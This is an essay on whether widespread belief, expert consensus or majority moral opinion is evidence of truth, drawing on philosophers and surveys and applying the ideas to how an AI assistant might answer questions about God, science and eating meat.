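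Earlier defenders of the argument worried that a single sincere atheist might refute it. The 17th-century philosopher Pierre Gassendi dismissed atheists as "intellectual monstrosities". Warman and De Brasi show that the argument is stronger if some people are atheists, because universal belief would be as suspicious as the authoritarian leader in their example winning 100 percent of the vote. If the evidence for God is real but inconclusive, and people are fallible, we should expect some of them to miss or misread it.

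The majority who believe in God is well short of unanimous, so it passes this test worldwide. It does less well country by country. Belief is nearly universal in some places and a minority view in others, although the evidence people cite, such as the order of nature, is much the same everywhere. Upbringing and social pressure would produce this pattern. If belief were mainly a response to shared evidence, it should vary less from place to place.

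### The trade-off between breadth and content

The majority shrinks as the claim gets more specific, so Braddock counts believers in a *High God*, a supreme being who created or governs all of reality, and estimates that they make up about 90 percent of the world's population. A High God need not be perfectly good or all-powerful, and may exist alongside lesser gods. De Cruz estimates that about 70 percent believe in God, if "God" covers the monotheistic strands of Hinduism and similar traditions.

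Braddock's figure is probably too high even for a High God. Braddock supports it by listing Christians and Muslims (55 percent of the world), Hindus (15), followers of folk religions (6) and people with no religious affiliation (16), who add up to 92 percent. Nearly everyone in those groups would have to believe in a High God to reach 90 percent, but Braddock says only that most ordinary Hindus do, along with many of the folk religionists and the unaffiliated.

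Philosophers disagree about whether even the broad majority shares a single belief. Dobrzeniecki thinks the variety of gods shows only that humans tend to be religious. Warman and De Brasi compare believers to physicists who agree that subatomic particles exist but disagree about how they interact. Kelly points out that the answer may depend on whether "God" is a name or something closer to a title. If it is a name, a Muslim who becomes a Christian can still believe in the same being while changing their mind about what it is like. If it is closer to a title, as the philosopher Mark Johnston argues, people with very different ideas of God may not be talking about the same being.

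The Catholic philosopher Peter Kreeft defends the broad claim by comparing it with the old belief that the Sun orbits the Earth. People were wrong about the motion, but the Sun was real. Likewise, he thinks believers may be wrong about the details of God, but he finds it hard to accept that billions of people have loved and revered something that never existed. Internet Infidels' *Undermining the Argument from Common Consent* responds with the example of the luminiferous ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light through space. They had respectable evidence for it, but it doesn't exist. Kreeft's comparison works only if God is more like the Sun than like the ether, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

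Even if the argument succeeds, it adds little support for any particular religion. Suppose the calculation raises your confidence in some High God from 50 to 60 percent, and one religion's account of God started at 5 percent. If each account predicts widespread belief equally well, that account rises to 6 percent, and all its rivals rise in the same proportion. Believers counted as evidence for a High God can't also be counted as evidence for one religion's account. A Muslim's belief may support the existence of a creator, but not the Trinity, which Islam denies.

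An assistant that followed the majority on every religious question would end up with a religion that almost nobody holds. Most people believe in a god of some kind, but only a minority believes each of the claims that Jesus rose from the dead, that Muhammad was God's messenger and that Krishna is divine. The assistant would therefore endorse a vague creator and reject the distinctive teachings of every major faith.

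### What an assistant can say about God

If a user asks whether God exists, an assistant can say that most people believe in a god and that some philosophers treat this as evidence. It should add that the strength of this evidence depends on how likely people would be to believe in God if there were none. It can fairly call the evidence weak. De Cruz reaches that conclusion after a sympathetic review, and Warman and De Brasi, who defend the argument, say they don't know whether it supports theism. Braddock calls the evidence good but leaves open whether the evidence as a whole favours theism. None of this would justify an assistant in endorsing God's existence or calling it probable because many people believe in it. The weakness of the argument doesn't support atheism either, since the other arguments for God are unaffected.

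Some users will ask, "Can billions of people be wrong?" The answer is yes, whatever the truth about God, so an assistant can say so without taking a side. Most Christians believe that Jesus was the son of God, and most of the rest of the world doesn't. If he was, billions of people are missing something important, and if he wasn't, a very large number of Christians are mistaken.

An assistant should take the same stance on the claims of a religion with few members as on those of a religion with a billion. Christians outnumber Jews by more than 150 to 1, but few people would say this ratio helps settle their disagreement about whether Jesus rose from the dead. If an assistant declines to say whether the resurrection happened, it should also decline to say whether the founder of a movement with 3,000 members received a revelation. It should describe both beliefs in similar language, rather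 than writing that Christians "believe" and members of the small movement "claim". It also shouldn't call a group a cult because it is small or new.

An assistant can take the same stance toward large and small groups and still reach different verdicts on their claims. If a small group's leader predicted that the world would end in 2012, the assistant can say that it didn't. It can tell a user just as plainly that the Earth is far older than the 6,000 years their large church teaches. It should also warn users about any group, large or small, that cuts members off from their families or takes their savings. In each case the assistant is responding to evidence about what a group teaches or does, and that evidence would be the same if the group were larger.

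## Counting only experts

An assistant that tells a user the Earth is billions of years old is relying on geologists, and people who think the Earth is young far outnumber them. Trusting the smaller group is reasonable because of what geologists know and how they learned it. But an expert consensus is still a count of people, and its value as evidence depends on their competence and independence, just as a poll's does.

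The odds formula for independent voters shows how much those two conditions matter. Suppose ten research teams each have an 80 percent chance of answering a question correctly, and each uses a different method. If all ten accept a claim, each multiplies its odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, for a combined factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. A 60–40 split among millions of people who are right 51 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.01 between their errors, multiplies the odds by only about 2.2. But if the ten teams all relied on one instrument, their agreement might multiply the odds by only 4, the same as a single team's answer. Professors can also follow a guru, though Goldman thinks scientists usually have some independence from one another because they have reason to criticise each other's work.

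In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi disputes the assumption that experts are competent, citing evidence that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even than chance, and that they have much the same cognitive biases as novices. This is a good reason to distrust an expert's forecast of a war or an election. It matters much less for the accepted age of the Earth, which rests on measurements that many laboratories have repeated by different methods.

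### How a non-expert can judge experts

Before counting experts, a non-expert has to decide who they are. In *Experts*, Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, and the skill to answer new questions about it. A non-expert usually can't check which beliefs are true, so Goldman suggests five kinds of indirect evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what others think of their competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

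Arguments can help even a listener who can't fully assess them. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into speed and polish, which a well-coached witness can fake, and the same caution applies to an assistant comparing two fluent articles. Experts' interests are often easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofits and 5 percent of those funded by drug companies.

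Track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because anybody can later check some claims that only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but everyone there will know on the day. Astronomers have passed that kind of test many times. Neither theologians nor atheist philosophers have a comparable record on whether God exists.

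In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) turns similar ideas into a checklist for anyone with a high-school education and web access. Anderson ranks laypeople lowest in expertise, then scientists from other fields, then researchers who publish regularly on the subject, with the field's leaders at the top. Conflicts of interest and quotations out of context count against a person's honesty. Avoiding peer review or repeating a claim without responding to a refutation counts against their sense of responsibility.

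Anderson illustrates the last of these with an evolution denier who says that no fossils show a transition between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from four-legged land animals to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. Even a listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

Anderson advises laypeople to accept a conclusion once the vast majority of a diverse group of trustworthy experts agree on it, even if a handful dissent, and to suspend judgment until then. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more sceptical about choosing between experts who disagree. It argues that judging the issue for oneself is extremely unpromising, since the experts have better training, and questions whether tests of the experts reliably lead to a better justified judgment. This scepticism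 seems right for close disputes, in which one side may have better credentials and the other fewer conflicts of interest. The tests work better for identifying disputes that only look close.

Checking individual experts doesn't help much if their whole field is wrong. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), gives three conditions under which knowledge is the best explanation of an agreement. The experts must share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so that they are agreeing on the same thing. Varied lines of evidence must appear to support the claim, and the experts must not ignore or suppress contrary evidence. They must also be socially diverse, which makes it less likely that a common interest or prejudice explains their agreement.

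Miller's third condition rules out some cases that meet the second. Suppose epidemiologists and chemists all conclude, from quite different studies, that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and that tobacco companies funded every study. The evidence is still varied, but the funding explains the agreement at least as well as knowledge does.

Experts may also deliberately hide their disagreements. Anderson treats reports from bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences as evidence of a consensus, and they usually are. But Miller describes a 1956 Academy report on atomic radiation in which leading geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject as their own, and they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

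### Human evolution

In 2014 Pew surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a large general scientific society, and 98 percent said that humans have evolved over time. Only 65 percent of American adults said the same. Part of that gap came from Pew's old two-question format. When asked in a single question, 80 percent of the public accepts human evolution, so the real gap is probably closer to 18 points than 33.

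Many of the society's members are chemists, engineers or physicians, who stand fairly low on Anderson's ladder for this question. Their agreement mostly shows that they trust biologists. The biologists' agreement is stronger evidence because it satisfies Miller's conditions about as well as any consensus does. Fossils, anatomy and genetics could have contradicted one another but don't. For example, humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes and the other great apes have 24, which suggested that two chromosomes had fused in our ancestors. In 1991 geneticists found traces of this fusion in human chromosome 2.

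Biologists who accept human evolution also come from many countries and religions, and they have little reason to protect the theory, since anyone who overturned it would become famous. An assistant that knows all this can be nearly certain that humans evolved, and would have no reason to be less certain if the society's figure were 94 percent.

### Measuring a consensus

Researchers can estimate agreement by reading the literature or by asking scientists. Anderson cites a 2004 review of papers on climate change. Of those papers, 75 percent endorsed or took for granted the view that humans are changing the climate, 25 percent took no position, and none rejected it. Literature reviews count prolific authors repeatedly and can miss doubts that scientists keep to themselves. Surveys avoid those problems but often get few replies.

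Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (2024), tried to solve this with a ten-second survey. In June 2023 they emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, usually through a colleague at the same institution. They asked how strongly each scientist agreed that science had established "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. About a third (6,807) replied, and 93.2 percent of them agreed or strongly agreed.

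That figure is surprisingly low for something so well established. Including physicists doesn't explain it, because 93.5 percent of them agreed. The question's wording explains some of it. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78 percent agreed. When the team asked scientists there again, in Spanish, whether scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes COVID-19, 142 of the 143 who replied agreed. Some respondents elsewhere may have believed that science never puts anything beyond doubt. One explained that a virus triggers the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses help cause it. According to Coda Story, an earlier pilot question about the colour of grass had started a fierce argument about whether grass has a colour.

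These results challenge an earlier proposal by Peter Vickers, who led the survey. In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers argues that some scientific claims are so secure that no future discovery will overturn them. A claim qualifies if at least 95 percent of the relevant scientists would call it an established fact and their scientific community is large, international and diverse. Vickers says that no claim meeting these criteria has ever been overturned.

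By that standard, if all the survey's respondents count as the relevant scientists, it isn't an established fact that a virus causes COVID-19. A defender could reply that better wording would lift the figure above 95, as it did in Argentina, but then a pollster's choice of words can decide whether something is a fact. The scoring can also decide it, because leaving out the "neutral" answers or giving "strongly agree" double weight changes the percentage. Vickers and colleagues concede that someone asked whether health scientists have reached 95 percent agreement could reasonably respond, "That's a bad question."

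The historical claim is also hard to test, because nobody ran such surveys for most of the history of science. If a past consensus turned out to be wrong, one can always suspect that it fell short of 95 percent or that the community wasn't diverse enough. Critics have complained that the diversity condition is vague. In *Don’t we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers replies that all three reviewers of the book containing the proposal seem to accept that some scientific claims are established facts. That is true, but they disagree with him about how to recognise those facts.

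Vickers and colleagues now prefer to judge consensus against a baseline rather than a fixed cut-off. If 93 percent of scientists agree that a virus causes COVID-19, then 93 percent agreement on a similarly worded statement about climate change would also indicate a solid consensus. A baseline is also better than a fixed cut-off for grading an assistant's answers. An assistant that cites "97 percent of scientists" should say which scientists and what they agreed to. It should not hedge just because the figure drops to 92 percent in a differently worded survey.

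Baselines also help with petitions. The Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, has collected more than 1,000 signatures from scientists who doubt Darwinian evolution, including mathematicians, surgeons and civil engineers. Vickers and colleagues point out that the world has at least 10 million scientists if all those professions count, so 1,000 dissenters are compatible with 99.99 percent agreement. Actual agreement may be lower, since many doubters may not have signed. Still, an assistant that mentions the number of signatures should also mention how many scientists there are.

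### When the experts are wrong

For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. Miller attributes the mistake to several unrelated causes. An influential 1954 paper appeared to refute the theory that bacteria caused ulcers, and the paper's author was far more prominent than the theory's supporters. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies had little reason to look for a short cure when patients were taking antacids for years. In 1984 Barry Marshall swallowed the bacterium to challenge the consensus, and he and Robin Warren eventually won a Nobel Prize for their work.

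Anderson's ladder would have given more weight to the wrong side, because it ranks a field's leaders highest. Miller's conditions do better, because the experts were dismissing evidence that contradicted them and one industry stood to gain from their agreement. This is much easier to see now than in 1980, when a non-expert would have found the acid theory in every textbook.

In 1985, a good assistant would have told a patient with an ulcer that most doctors blamed acid, that new evidence pointed to a bacterium, and that the question was less settled than it appeared in textbooks. It would not have needed to say that Marshall and Warren were right. Most people who challenge a medical consensus are wrong, and an assistant that sided with every determined dissenter would have given far more bad advice than good.

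### Philosophers on God

An expert majority can also reflect who chose to enter the field. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers, 67 percent accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19 percent theism. But in the 2009 survey, 72 percent of specialists in philosophy of religion (34 of 47) accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 15 percent of all respondents.

If expertise means knowing the arguments for and against God, specialists in philosophy of religion are more expert than other philosophers. But religious people are more likely to want to spend a career on the subject, and that could explain the whole difference in belief between the two groups. Suppose 15 percent of young philosophers are theists, and theists are 15 times as likely as the rest to specialise in philosophy of religion. Theists will then make up (15 × 15) / (15 × 15 + 85), or about 73 percent, of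 the specialists, even if no argument changes anyone's mind. Knowing how many specialists changed their minds after studying the arguments, and in which direction, would be more informative than knowing how many are theists.

The same suspicion applies to the atheist majority. Religious students may avoid philosophy departments or go into theology, and those who stay may adopt their teachers' views. Only 23 percent of the philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers invited completed the 2020 survey. Bourget and Chalmers don't offer the results as a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophers' views converge on the truth. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that it is too quick to infer from the survey that the case for God is weak, partly because appeals to authority are generally suspect in philosophy.

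Disagreement among philosophers limits how reliable they can be as a group on this question. If 67 percent give one answer and 19 percent give the opposite one, at most 67 percent are right. Whichever side is correct, the group can't be as reliable here as astronomers are on eclipses.

Goldman distinguishes expertise on a field's main questions, such as whether God exists, from expertise on secondary ones, such as what the best arguments are and how people have answered them. Philosophers of religion, theists and atheists alike, are plainly experts in the secondary sense. An assistant should rely on them heavily when it explains the argument from evil or the replies to it, but it should not treat their majority view as the answer to whether God exists. The survey suggests similar caution about whether eating meat is wrong, even if we set aside the question of whether moral experts exist.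 In 2020, 48 percent of philosophers thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, while 45 percent thought it wrong.

### Whether an assistant should defer

Most advice about trusting experts assumes that the listener can't assess the evidence. *Second level evidence for future-proof science* sets out Vickers's version of this assumption, which is that the evidence for a scientific claim can be so vast and specialised that no scientist could master it all, and anyone who did would still see it from an individual and possibly biased perspective. Volume is less of a problem for an AI system that can read thousands of papers in an afternoon, but the limits of an individual perspective matter more, because a million copies of one model share the same biases and amount to one opinion.

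Recent work, such as Sokal's, mostly treats deference as a default that good reasons can override. Anthropic's constitution goes further and puts the evidence first. Journalists have a similar problem, since they report on experts without being experts. A Reuters Institute paper (2026) on how journalists should judge experts discusses where the "consensus model" fails and what counts as "enough" evidence.

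How often an assistant should trust its own assessment over the experts' depends on how its accuracy compares with theirs. Suppose experts are right on 95 percent of yes-or-no questions in a field, a model is right on 90 percent, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, the model will be right and the experts wrong on about 45, while the experts will be right and the model wrong on about 95. So when they disagree, the model is right only about 32 percent of the time.

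| Model's accuracy | How often the model is right in a disagreement, if experts are right 95% of the time | The same, if experts are right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 63% |
| 90% | 32% | 79% |
| 95% | 50% | 89% |
| 98% | 72% | 95% |

A model's errors are probably related to the experts' errors, since the model learned much of what it knows from them. Shared errors make the less accurate side less likely to be right when the two disagree. If, out of 100 questions, both are right on 89, only the experts are right on 6, and only the model is right on 1, then the model is right in only one disagreement out of seven.

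A developer should therefore measure a model's accuracy separately in each field, since a model that is reliable in chemistry may be unreliable in nutrition. The most important questions to test are those where the model disagreed with most experts and later evidence showed who was right. This applies Goldman's track-record test to the assistant. Without such a record, the assistant should generally defer to experts who are competent and reasonably independent, even when its own reasoning seems persuasive.

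Evidence should override expert opinion when the assistant can check the answer directly. If a famous mathematician makes an arithmetic mistake, or a historian misquotes a document that the assistant can read, the number of people who repeated the error doesn't matter. Evidence should also count for more than the consensus when experts agree for reasons other than knowledge, as when Soviet biologists endorsed Lysenko's theories out of fear. A large, well-run new trial may also justify departing from expert guidelines that predate it.

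In most other cases, contrary evidence should lower the assistant's confidence in the expert consensus but not make it reject that consensus. The assistant should also tell the user that it is departing from expert opinion and why, so the user can check its reasons or ask someone else. This matters most in medicine, where a patient may act on the answer.

As experts use AI, an assistant will find it harder to judge how much to defer to them. If most researchers in a field ask the same assistant to review the evidence, their errors will start to resemble its own. If the assistant then took their agreement as confirmation, it would partly be counting its own opinion again.

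## Majority opinion on moral questions

Academic philosophers are almost evenly divided on whether eating meat is wrong, so an assistant can't settle the question by counting them. Most other people think it is permissible. That majority could matter for two reasons. It might be *evidence* that eating meat is permissible, just as a class's agreement on a chemistry question is evidence about the answer. Or it might have *authority* over shared rules, whether or not it is right. If a town votes to keep its slaughterhouse open, residents who voted against it shouldn't sabotage it, but they can go on thinking it is wrong.

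### Being right and being in charge

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions, and argues that knowing best what should be done doesn't give someone that power. He calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more about medicine than their patients do, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, which Estlund thinks must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including many mistaken ones. Even if the pope knows God's will, it doesn't follow that anyone may force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine.

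Fairness alone doesn't explain why majorities have authority. Flipping a coin between two proposals would also treat everyone equally and be much cheaper than an election. Few people would accept it, because they expect voters to do at least somewhat better than a coin. Estlund compares a vote to a jury trial. A jailer who privately thinks the jury was wrong shouldn't release the convict on that ground alone, partly because trials tend to get things right. Within limits, a democratic law can likewise bind people who correctly believe it is unjust. But Estlund adds that the vote gives them no great reason to change their opinions about justice, which they may form using whatever sources and methods they think best.

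In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that "because I know best", if true, is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also thinks that Estlund's appeal to what reasonable people could accept is nearly circular. Caplan's comparison is hard to dispute as advice about what to believe, since someone who really does know best is a better guide than a crowd. But Estlund's claim is about who may give orders, and he grants in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that a ruling majority bosses people as much as a panel of experts would.

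Users can ignore an assistant's advice, for example that eating meat is wrong, so the assistant doesn't need a majority's permission to have a view. A majority's authority over laws also gives it no reason to share the majority's opinion. That authority matters when a user wants help with something that a common rule covers. If someone wants to hide income from a tax they consider unjust, the assistant could agree that the tax is unjust and still refuse to help, because the law came from a fair and reasonably careful process. If a school asks whether its canteen should go vegetarian, the wishes of pupils and parents are directly relevant because the menu affects all of them.

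The scale of an assistant's influence complicates this. A friend who recommends vegetarianism affects a few people, but an assistant that recommends it to hundreds of millions may change what the majority thinks, and so what laws it passes. That is a good reason to be cautious about taking sides, but it applies equally to repeating the majority's view, which could make a mistaken majority harder to correct.

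### Whether a moral majority is probably right

Condorcet's theorem would make a huge majority almost infallible about morality if its assumptions held. The theorem assumes that voters are competent and independent. Applied to morality, it would also need a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, and people who report what they think is right rather than what suits them. Views about eating meat meet these conditions poorly. Most people grew up eating it among others who ate it, and would have to change their habits or feel guilty if they decided it was wrong.

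Estlund doubts that Condorcet's jury theorem can support democracy. Many choices have more than two options. Someone thinking about meat can give it up, eat less of it, or buy only from farms that treat animals well, and a yes-or-no poll hides those differences. More seriously, people can easily do worse than a coin flip. Their opinions on a subject tend to form a system, and if the system is bad, they may be wrong nearly every time. Estlund's example is a systematically racist or sexist society voting on matters of race or sex. Under Condorcet's other assumptions, a larger electorate would then make the wrong answer more likely.

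For most of recorded history, most people whose opinions survive treated slavery as a normal part of life, and an assistant that followed them would have done the same. A defender of majority opinion can reply that these majorities left out the enslaved, who far outnumbered free people on the sugar islands of the Caribbean. On this view, societies corrected their moral errors by letting more people take part, and a majority of all adults deserves more trust than a majority of property-owning men.

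Swiss referendums give this reply some support. In 1959 about two thirds of voters, all of them men, rejected letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 about two thirds approved it. The electorate was still entirely male, so the change came from men changing their minds and from younger men replacing older ones. But in 1985 the Swiss narrowly approved a law that made husbands and wives equal partners in marriage, and surveys afterwards suggested that most men had voted against it, so in that case including women did change the result.

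These examples count as corrections only if women were entitled to equality. If the only evidence for that is that most people now believe it, the argument is circular, because any change in opinion would look like progress to the people who hold the new one. The arguments for equality and against slavery provide better evidence, and they don't depend on how many people accept them. New participants also helped partly by describing what a practice did to them, which more people without that experience couldn't have done.

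Majorities have been right about some moral questions. Most people in most societies have thought it wrong to murder a neighbour, for example, but a rule against murder protects nearly everyone. Majorities have done worst when they gained from a practice that harmed others. This suggests a rough test that an assistant can apply without first deciding who is right: a majority's approval is weaker evidence if its members benefit from what they approve of. Most people enjoy meat, so their approval of eating it is weak evidence that it is permissible, and extending the vote can't help because animals can't vote.

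### If there are no moral facts

Treating a majority as evidence assumes that moral questions have correct answers. *Non-cognitivists* think that moral judgments are closer to desires than to beliefs. On a simple version of this view, a poll about the ethics of eating meat measures how people feel about it, and there is no moral fact that those feelings could be evidence for.

Some forms of relativism would give majorities a larger role. If "wrong" just meant "against the standards of this society", a good survey could nearly settle whether eating meat is wrong in Texas or in Rajasthan, where most people are vegetarian. But then anyone who opposed slavery in a society that accepted it would have been mistaken by definition, which is very hard to believe. Other theories tie moral truth to each person's own commitments, so a neighbour's opinion hardly matters. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard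 also starts from commitments, but *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains that she thinks everyone capable of acting shares the important ones. On her theory, moral questions have the same answer for everybody, and a majority can be right or wrong about them.

Hills (2013) points out in *Moral Testimony* that someone who decided there was no moral truth, knowledge or justified belief should stop making moral judgments. Such a person would have no reason to adopt the majority's judgments instead. So an assistant can decline to treat popularity as proof without knowing whether moral facts exist. Only the kind of relativism that defines wrongness by a society's standards would make a poll decisive.

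### Taking someone's word on a moral question

Even if moral facts exist, many philosophers find it odd to believe a moral claim because someone else does. Hills imagines a person who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat, asks a friend, and simply adopts the friend's answer. The oddity comes from relying on *pure moral testimony*, a verdict such as "it is wrong to eat animals" given without reasons. Nobody objects to trusting the friend about whether animals can suffer, or to considering the friend's reasons. A poll result is also pure moral testimony, since it reports many people's verdicts without their reasons.

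Sarah McGrath has used this oddity to challenge the view that there are objective moral facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates the puzzle with two people who defer to experts. Luc believes the city of Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert told him so, and John believes eating meat is permissible because someone he regards as a moral expert told him so. Only John's deference seems strange. If there are moral facts that are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and John's deference should be as reasonable as Luc's.

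Hills explains the difference by appealing to the value of *moral understanding*, a grasp of why something is right or wrong. Suppose eating meat is wrong. Someone who understands why can explain it in their own words and work out what follows for oysters or leather. Someone who has only heard that it is wrong may be unable to do either. Hills also thinks that praiseworthy actions are done for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody said it was right does the right thing, but the action has less moral worth than if the shopkeeper saw why cheating is wrong. Hills accepts that children may need to defer to others, as may adults who have good reason to think their own judgment is biased.

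In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch defends deference more strongly. He agrees that there is something "fishy" about it, but argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. If someone else is more likely to be right, deferring to them can be admirable and even obligatory. If you would make the right decision about a dying parent's care 70 percent of the time, and an experienced friend would make it 90 percent of the time, relying on yourself would triple the risk of wronging your parent. Enoch thinks deference seems fishy because we expect a good person to respond emotionally to the parent's pain itself, rather than to the abstract thought that some option is wrong.

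*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a third explanation: John's deference looks suspicious because we assume the person he defers to is no better placed to judge than he is. If that is the only problem, the opinions of a thousand people who judged independently could still outweigh his own. But if Hills is right that understanding is what matters, even worldwide agreement couldn't supply it, because knowing how many people hold a view doesn't tell you their reasons for it.

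Hills seems right about what people should aim for, and Enoch about what to do when time is short and a mistake would hurt someone else. Neither argument supports giving much weight to a poll about eating meat. Enoch's would support it only if the majority were more likely to be right than the person deferring to it, and a majority that benefits from eating meat may well not be.

### Whether moral philosophers judge better

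Moral philosophers may be no better than other people at ignoring irrelevant details when they judge moral cases, which weakens one reason for an assistant to defer to them rather than to the public. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of hypothetical cases in different orders. The order influenced all the groups' judgments to a similar degree. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which is more troubling because principles are supposed to correct for unreliable reactions to cases.

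Three years later, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) added a test of wording. In the standard version of this test, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and will otherwise save nobody. People tend to prefer the certain option when the question says that it will save 200, and the gamble when the question says that 400 will die under the certain option, although the two descriptions are equivalent. Wording and order affected philosophers as much as they did other academics, and making participants pause to consider other versions of the problem didn't reduce the effects. According to a draft of the same study, *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, philosophers who reported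 expertise on the issues tested were no less affected.

Later evidence is slightly more favourable to ethicists. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) describes a larger study in which the philosophers Horvath and Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but overall they had a small advantage over the laypeople.

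These experiments mostly concern quick reactions to artificial cases. A philosopher's opinion on meat may rest on years of argument and could be steadier than a reaction to a runaway trolley. Stable judgments aren't necessarily accurate, though, since a fanatic's can be stable too. The results do suggest that an assistant shouldn't assume a philosopher's intuitions are more reliable than other people's. The public may not look to philosophers for moral expertise anyway. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, found that laypeople associate moral experts with good character and concern for others, and consider formal training less important for them than for other experts. Laypeople suggested professional judges as an example, but the judges themselves didn't claim those qualities and had little belief in moral expertise.

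### Weighting views by credence

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that when people are unsure which moral view is correct, their decisions, such as what to eat, should depend on their *credence* in each view, meaning how probable they think it is, and on how much is at stake if it is true. They give three reasons not to be too sure of any disputed moral view. The first is that ethics is difficult and mistakes are easy to make. The second is that equally intelligent, well-read and reflective people disagree. The third is that people are generally overconfident, and those who say they are 98 percent certain of something are wrong about 30 percent of the time.

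This method doesn't use the number of people who hold a view. Other people's opinions can change a credence only to the extent that they are evidence, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord stress the opinions of people who have thought carefully about the issue.

One argument compares moral uncertainty with ordinary uncertainty about facts. Julia is considering whether to speed round a blind corner. There is probably nobody in the road, but she still shouldn't speed, because she would risk severely injuring someone to save a minute or two. Harry is choosing between meat and a vegetarian dish that he would enjoy less. He thinks animals probably don't matter morally, but if they do, eating meat is a grave wrong. The same reasoning seems to favour the vegetarian dish.

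Suppose, with invented numbers, that eating the meat is as bad as losing 100 points if it is gravely wrong, and involves no loss if it isn't. Harry would enjoy the vegetarian dish 10 points less. If his credence that eating meat is gravely wrong is 20 percent, the expected loss from eating it is 0.2 × 100 = 20 points, more than the 10 he would lose with the vegetarian dish. He should order the vegetarian dish, even though he is 80 percent confident that eating meat isn't gravely wrong. The meat becomes the better choice only if his credence falls below 10 percent.

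Weighting the views by how many people hold them could reverse this decision. If 5 percent of people think eating meat is gravely wrong, the expected cost of the meat falls to 5 and Harry should order it. But the 5 percent measures how common the belief is, and Harry needs to know how likely it is to be true.

Majority opinion can properly affect Harry's decision by changing his credence. Suppose he starts with a 25 percent credence that eating meat is gravely wrong, or odds of 1 to 3, and then learns that most people think it is permissible. He estimates that the chance of most people thinking so is 90 percent if it is permissible and 70 percent if it is gravely wrong, because people like meat and would be slow to condemn it. His odds fall to (1/3) × (0.7/0.9), or about 0.26, which is a credence of about 21 percent. This drop is too small to change what he should order. To lower his credence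 to 10 percent, majority acceptance would have to be three times as likely if eating meat is permissible as if it is gravely wrong.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord warn against concluding that everyone who is uncertain should become a vegetarian. Buying meat leads farmers to raise more animals, and on some views it is good to bring animals into existence if they have fairly good lives, as some farm animals, such as cows and sheep, appear to. Suppose Harry has a 15 percent credence in a view on which his buying beef is worth 80 points, as well as his 20 percent credence that it is gravely wrong. The expected loss from buying the beef is then 20 − 12 = 8, which makes it slightly better than the vegetarian dish. This reasoning doesn't support buying factory-farmed chicken if the chickens' lives aren't worth living.

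The sums also require wrongness to be measured on the same scale across different moral theories, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord consider one of the most serious problems for their approach. A related problem is *fanaticism*. If eating one chicken carries a penalty of a billion points under some theory, a credence of one in a million in that theory adds 1,000 points to the sum and outweighs everything else. They think their full account can avoid this, but the calculation with invented numbers in Harry's case can't. Non-cognitivists may also deny that people have credences in moral claims at all. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that this is a problem for non-cognitivism, because people plainly have moral doubts and these aren't just weak desires. For example, a depressed person may lose the motivation to do charity work without becoming less sure that it is right.

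### Three policies for an assistant

If a user asks whether eating meat is wrong, an AI assistant could report what people think, survey the arguments, or give its own view.

People can check an assistant's report of how opinion is distributed, and the report is useful when the question concerns a rule that everyone would share. Someone campaigning for a ban on fur farming needs to know whether voters would support it. But a user who asks whether eating meat is wrong hasn't asked how many people do it without guilt, and may take "most people think it's fine" as a hint to stop worrying. An assistant should give the figures if the user asks for them or has to make a decision with other people, and it should say that they don't show who is right.

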